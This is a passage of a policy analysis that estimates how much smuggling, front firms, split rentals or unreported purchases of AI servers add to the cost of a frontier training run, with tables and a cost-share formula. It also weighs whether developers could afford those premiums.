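At late-2026 prices, a frontier-scale run on smuggled servers would cost about four times as much as the same run on servers bought openly. Buying through a front firm in an open market would add about 10% to 30%, and splitting a rental among many providers would add 29% to 166%. These figures include the cost of the chips only for the time the run uses them. Buying the whole cluster of smuggled servers would cost about 11 times as much as the run itself, and that purchase price is the more relevant figure if authorities might seize the cluster.

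### The cost of the largest runs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the amortized cost of training 41 models, meaning the value the hardware lost during the final training run plus the cost of electricity. The two most expensive were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Costs at the frontier had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

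The largest training run with a detailed public estimate was for Grok 4, which the US developer xAI released in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It estimates the cost at $490 million both by multiplying the chip-hours by a rent of about $2 and by adding depreciation to the power bill. Both methods use the same chip-hour estimate, which relies on xAI's often vague public statements. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per hour, the same run would cost about $670 million.

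Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Grok 4's training run used about 24 times as much computing as GPT-4's and cost 12 times as much.

Later runs have probably cost more, but the leading developers rarely publish enough to tell. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost data through July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which would be about $400 million in 2023 dollars. Grok 4 or something close to it therefore still seems to hold the record among models with an estimate, though the database covers only some models.

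Two rough calculations suggest a higher figure for late 2026. If costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year after Grok 4, the largest run would now cost about $1.7 billion. The other calculation uses company spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Research and development took about 60% of the company's compute spending in 2025, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. If that share still holds and a tenth of research and development spending goes to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spends about $2.4 billion a year on them, probably over several models. A single frontier run in late 2026 therefore plausibly costs between $1 billion and $2 billion, though neither calculation would hold if developers greatly changed how they divide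 their compute.

### How much of the cost is servers

The premium applies only to the things a developer has to buy outside reporting channels, so its effect depends on their share of the total. Cottier and colleagues' shares are averages for frontier models released up to 2023. The newer ones come from Epoch AI's 2026 cost model of a one-gigawatt US data center full of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks:

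| Cost | Training runs up to 2023 | One-gigawatt data center, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 44% | 60%, with the rest of the server |
| Rest of the server | 29% | included above |
| Networking between servers | 17% | about 8% |
| Electricity | 9% | about 7% |
| Buildings and substations | left out | about 21% |
| Maintenance, site staff, taxes and other | left out | about 4% |

Epoch AI gives the 60% directly. The other percentages in that column follow from its totals: $38 billion to build, $0.9 billion a year to run, and $8.5 billion a year once the construction cost is spread over the life of the equipment. Each year's cost in the model includes 24% of the price of servers and networking and 13% of the price of buildings. These totals are consistent with about $24 billion for servers and networking and about $14 billion for buildings. An earlier Epoch AI estimate also put everything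 except computing hardware at $14 billion, which gives some support to this split.

Servers make up about 80% of the cost in the 2026 model when buildings are excluded, compared with 73% in the older study, which also left buildings out. With buildings included, the 2026 share is 60%.

Servers probably account for more than 60% of the annual cost for someone buying B300s in late 2026. At about 500 chips per megawatt, a gigawatt of servers at $550,000 each costs $34 billion, which raises their share to about 71%. The share also depends on how long servers last. If computing equipment lasts only three years, Epoch AI's annual total rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion, and servers account for roughly 70% of it. If the equipment lasts seven years, the total falls to $7 billion and the servers' share is roughly 54%.

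**Researchers and engineers** are a separate, large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that they made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of each of four models, including experiments and company shares paid to staff. More recent accounts suggest a slightly lower share. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, so staff made up 25% of the combined amount. At Z.ai, another Chinese developer, the share was 28% in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, but together they came to $2.9 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for research compute, so the staff share was at most 41%. All three companies' figures cover their entire staff, including people who do no research.

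If staff account for about a quarter of the development budget, servers account for about half of it (45% if they are 60% of the compute cost, 53% if they are 71%).

### The formula

The percentage added to the cost of a run is the sum of each cost share multiplied by its premium:

A = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here w is an item's share of the cost at open-market prices and m is the premium on that item. If servers are half the cost and nothing else gets more expensive, a 50% premium on servers adds 25% to the cost of the run.

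| Premium on servers | 50% share | 60% share | 70% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (2023 shell company model, H100) | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% (smuggled B200s, mid-2025) | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 200% (three times the open price) | 100% | 120% | 140% |
| 300% (four times the open price) | 150% | 180% | 210% |

Dealers in Shenzhen quote prices for whole servers, so the premium applies to the processors and memory as well as the accelerators. A 300% premium therefore adds 219% to the cost of a run, based on the full 73% share for servers. Using the 44% share for accelerators alone, from the same study, would understate the increase at 132%. For rented chips, the share is close to 100%, because the rent already covers the building and the electricity.

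Other items affect the total cost much less. Networking equipment accounts for 8% of it, so if that equipment also cost 50% more, it would add 4 percentage points. Even free electricity would save only about 7 points, which is too little to offset the higher price of servers.

The final run is also a small part of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. The data cover only these three companies, and the error bars are wide.

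The effect on the whole budget therefore depends on how much of its computing the developer has to hide. Suppose the premium raises the cost of the final run by 180%, and the developer does everything else on openly acquired chips. Its total bill for research compute then rises by 17% if the final run makes up the same share of that bill as at OpenAI, and by 41% if the share is the same as at MiniMax. If the experiments need smuggled chips too, the whole bill rises by 180%. A rule that covers only very large training runs is closer to the first case, and a ban on importing chips is closer to the second, although most Chinese developers can also use domestic or lawfully imported chips.

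### The cost of the cluster and the cost of the run

A cluster remains in use after the training run it was bought for, so its purchase price exceeds the run's amortized hardware cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortized cost of the run. The ratio for Grok 4 was about 14, based on Epoch AI's June 2025 valuation of the hardware in xAI's Colossus data center at more than $7 billion.

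The same distinction applies to the premium. A cluster of 100,000 B300s needs 12,500 servers. At $3 million each, the low end of Shenzhen dealers' asking prices in late November, they would cost $37.5 billion. The next table compares that total with the cost at three US prices: the usual baseline, the top of the likely range for late 2026, and the highest quote. It spreads the difference evenly over four years and assigns 100 days' worth to the training run.

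| US price per server | Cluster at the US price | Extra cost of the smuggled cluster | Share charged to a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $550,000 | $6.9 billion | $30.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $680,000 | $8.5 billion | $29.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $1.2 million | $15.0 billion | $22.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The choice of baseline affects the run's added cost less than it affects the price ratio. The ratio with a $550,000 baseline is more than twice the ratio with a $1.2 million baseline, but the extra cost charged to the run is only about a third higher.

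The result also depends on how fast servers lose value. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 28% of its value in a year because newer chips do more for the same money. Their formula assigns 8.8% of the price to a 100-day run on new hardware, compared with 6.8% under even depreciation over four years, which raises the $2.1 billion in the first row to $2.7 billion. Longer runs cost proportionally more. Epoch AI found that frontier training times have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Under even depreciation, a nine-month run would account for about $5.7 billion of the $30.6 billion.

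All of this assumes that the developer keeps using the servers for the rest of the four years. In several situations it can't, and then much more of the bill, or all of it, counts toward the cost of the run.

Seizure is the most obvious risk. At $3 million per server, a 100-day run uses up $2.6 billion of the cluster's $37.5 billion price. If there is a 10% chance that authorities seize the cluster when the run ends, the expected loss adds $3.5 billion, bringing the server cost of the run to $6.1 billion. At a 50% chance, the server cost is $20 billion. US authorities are unlikely to seize a cluster in China, but a country that enforces its own reporting law might seize one within its borders.

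A developer might also have no further use for the chips after the run. Companies normally go on to use a cluster to serve customers or train other models, but a developer trying to keep its cluster secret may be unable to do either. If it also can't sell the servers, the run costs their full purchase price.

If the buyer can resell the servers, its loss depends on how gray-market prices change in the meantime. A buyer that pays $3 million per server and resells at the same price 100 days later loses only the interest, about $0.9 billion for the cluster at 9% a year. If the US approves exports during those 100 days and the price drops to $550,000, the loss is $30.6 billion. Four-year depreciation gives a figure between these two, but it's a sensible estimate only for a buyer that expects to keep the servers.

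The total cost also matters to a buyer who has to borrow. A bank that lends against servers will want to know their resale value, and it may not accept smuggled ones as collateral.

### Four scenarios

A 100-day run with 100,000 B300s would cost an open developer about $784 million if it pays $550,000 per server, receives every server at once and uses them for four years. This figure excludes research staff and is based on servers making up 60% of the cost. A run with 10,000 B300s would cost $78 million. Measured in H100-equivalent hours, the larger run is about 2.4 times the size of Grok 4's, and the smaller run is about a quarter the size of Grok 4's.

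The next table shows how much each way of getting the chips adds to the cost of that run. In the two purchase scenarios where the buyer is hidden, the developer buys the smaller cluster over three months and the larger one over a year.

| Scenario | Added cost, 10,000 B300s | Added cost, 100,000 B300s | Measured or reported inputs | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled servers | 218% | 311% | Server prices in Shenzhen and the US | Starting ratio of 4, elasticities of 1, smuggling volume as estimated for 2025 |
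| Purchases through a front firm in an open market | 3–20% | 12–31% | US server price | Running costs, earnings from the firm's own chips |
| Rentals split among many providers | 29–111% | 29–166% | Rents by contract length | Start dates, number of providers |
| Lawful but unreported purchase | 0–7% | 0–7% | US server price | 10% bulk discount |

Every row except the rentals also assumes the 60% server share. With a 70% share, those percentages would be a sixth higher, but the extra dollars would stay the same, because the premium on a server doesn't depend on what the developer spends on buildings.

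**Smuggled servers** start at four times the open price. The earlier supply and demand model, with both elasticities set to 1, raises that by 11% for the small order and 29% for the large one. Chips that arrive early then sit idle. With the four-year life and 9% interest used earlier, an order that takes *t* years to arrive raises the cost per day of use by a factor of

(1 + 0.045*t*) / (1 − *t*/8)

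which is about 1.04 for three months and 1.19 for a year. The 100,000-chip order therefore ends up at 4 × 1.29 × 1.19, or 6.2 times the open price for each day of use. That is a premium of 518% on 60% of the cost.

The pace of buying has a large effect on the big cluster and little effect on the small one:

| Time to buy the smuggled servers | Added cost, 10,000 B300s | Added cost, 100,000 B300s |
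|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 218% | 563% |
| 6 months | 216% | 371% |
| 12 months | 234% | 311% |
| 24 months | 293% | 337% |

Buying the large cluster over about a year is close to the cheapest option. A faster purchase raises the price too much, and a slower one loses more to idle chips than it saves on price. The three-month figure is mostly theoretical, because that order would be twice what smugglers brought into China in an average quarter of 2025. The table also assumes that only the order itself moves prices, but prices were not stable in 2026.

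The starting price is the largest source of uncertainty. For the large cluster bought over a year, a ratio of 3 gives an added cost of 218%, and a ratio of 5 gives 404%. Supply elasticity matters less, with an added cost of 358% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 275% at 2. Failed orders and repairs, which brought the cost of a single server to 5.1 times the open price in the earlier example, would push the added cost slightly above 400%.

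**Front firms** add little to the cost of each chip if their own data centers pay for themselves, and up to 27% if their spare chips earn nothing. Much of the range in the table comes from waiting rather than from this premium. With no idle time, a front firm would add only 1% to 16% to the run at either size. A year may well be too short to acquire 100,000 chips, given that the alleged Supermicro channel handled about 80,000 in two years. If the chips also have to cross a closed border, the earlier break-even premium of 43% would add 26% to the run before any waiting.

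For **rentals**, the premium is lowest for a developer who would have rented on short contracts anyway and loses only the discount for a large order. It is highest for one who gives up a three-year contract and has to wait for all the providers to start, which takes one month for the small cluster or three months for the large one. Training across separate sites can also lower computing efficiency, which compounds the price premium. If rents are 29% higher and the chips do 20% less useful work, the run costs 61% more.

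These rental figures use an open rental as the baseline, but renting costs far more than owning the servers. Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that costs based on cloud prices were about twice those of owning the hardware. At the late-2026 rent of about $9.10 per chip-hour for a contract of a few months, the 100,000-chip run costs $2.2 billion, even if every chip starts on the same day. That is 2.8 times the $784 million for an owned cluster.

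Including the wait for late providers, the run costs about $3.2 billion on rented capacity, the same as on smuggled servers. The match is a coincidence, but it shows how expensive short-term capacity has become for everyone. The renter has no further commitment once the run ends, while the buyer of smuggled servers needs about $36 billion for the cluster and risks a collapse in its value.

Lawful but unreported purchases cost nothing extra unless the buyer splits its order and loses a bulk discount. A rule that only requires notification therefore adds almost nothing to the price of a hidden run, so any deterrent has to come from the chance of discovery and the penalty.

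### Whether developers could afford it

An extra $2.4 billion for a run on 100,000 smuggled B300s is comparable to what large developers already pay to get capacity quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5 billion of short-term compute turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. If short contracts cost 60% to 100% more than three-year ones, between $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion of that was a premium for not having signed earlier. Anthropic was not concealing its purchases, and it could pay this premium out of quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

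The cost of buying the cluster is a more serious obstacle. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a $36 billion cluster would take about 70% of a year's compute budget for one of the industry's biggest spenders. The cluster would supply 250,000 H100-equivalents, about 15% of the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's data centers hold.

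Smaller companies could not afford even the 10,000-chip run on smuggled servers. Using them would add $171 million to the run's cost, more than MiniMax spent on all its research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Buying the servers would cost about $3 billion.

A developer with a fixed budget would have to train a smaller model instead. If computing costs 4.1 times as much, the same budget buys about a quarter of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the developer would be ten or eleven months behind a competitor with the same budget who buys openly. A premium of 30% would put it only about two months behind.

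Instead of paying the premium, a developer could wait for algorithms to improve. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year, with a range of 2 to 6. At the central estimate, a developer limited to a quarter of the computing could match today's open run in about 15 months without buying more chips. The wait would be about nine months at the fast end of the range and about two years at the slow end.
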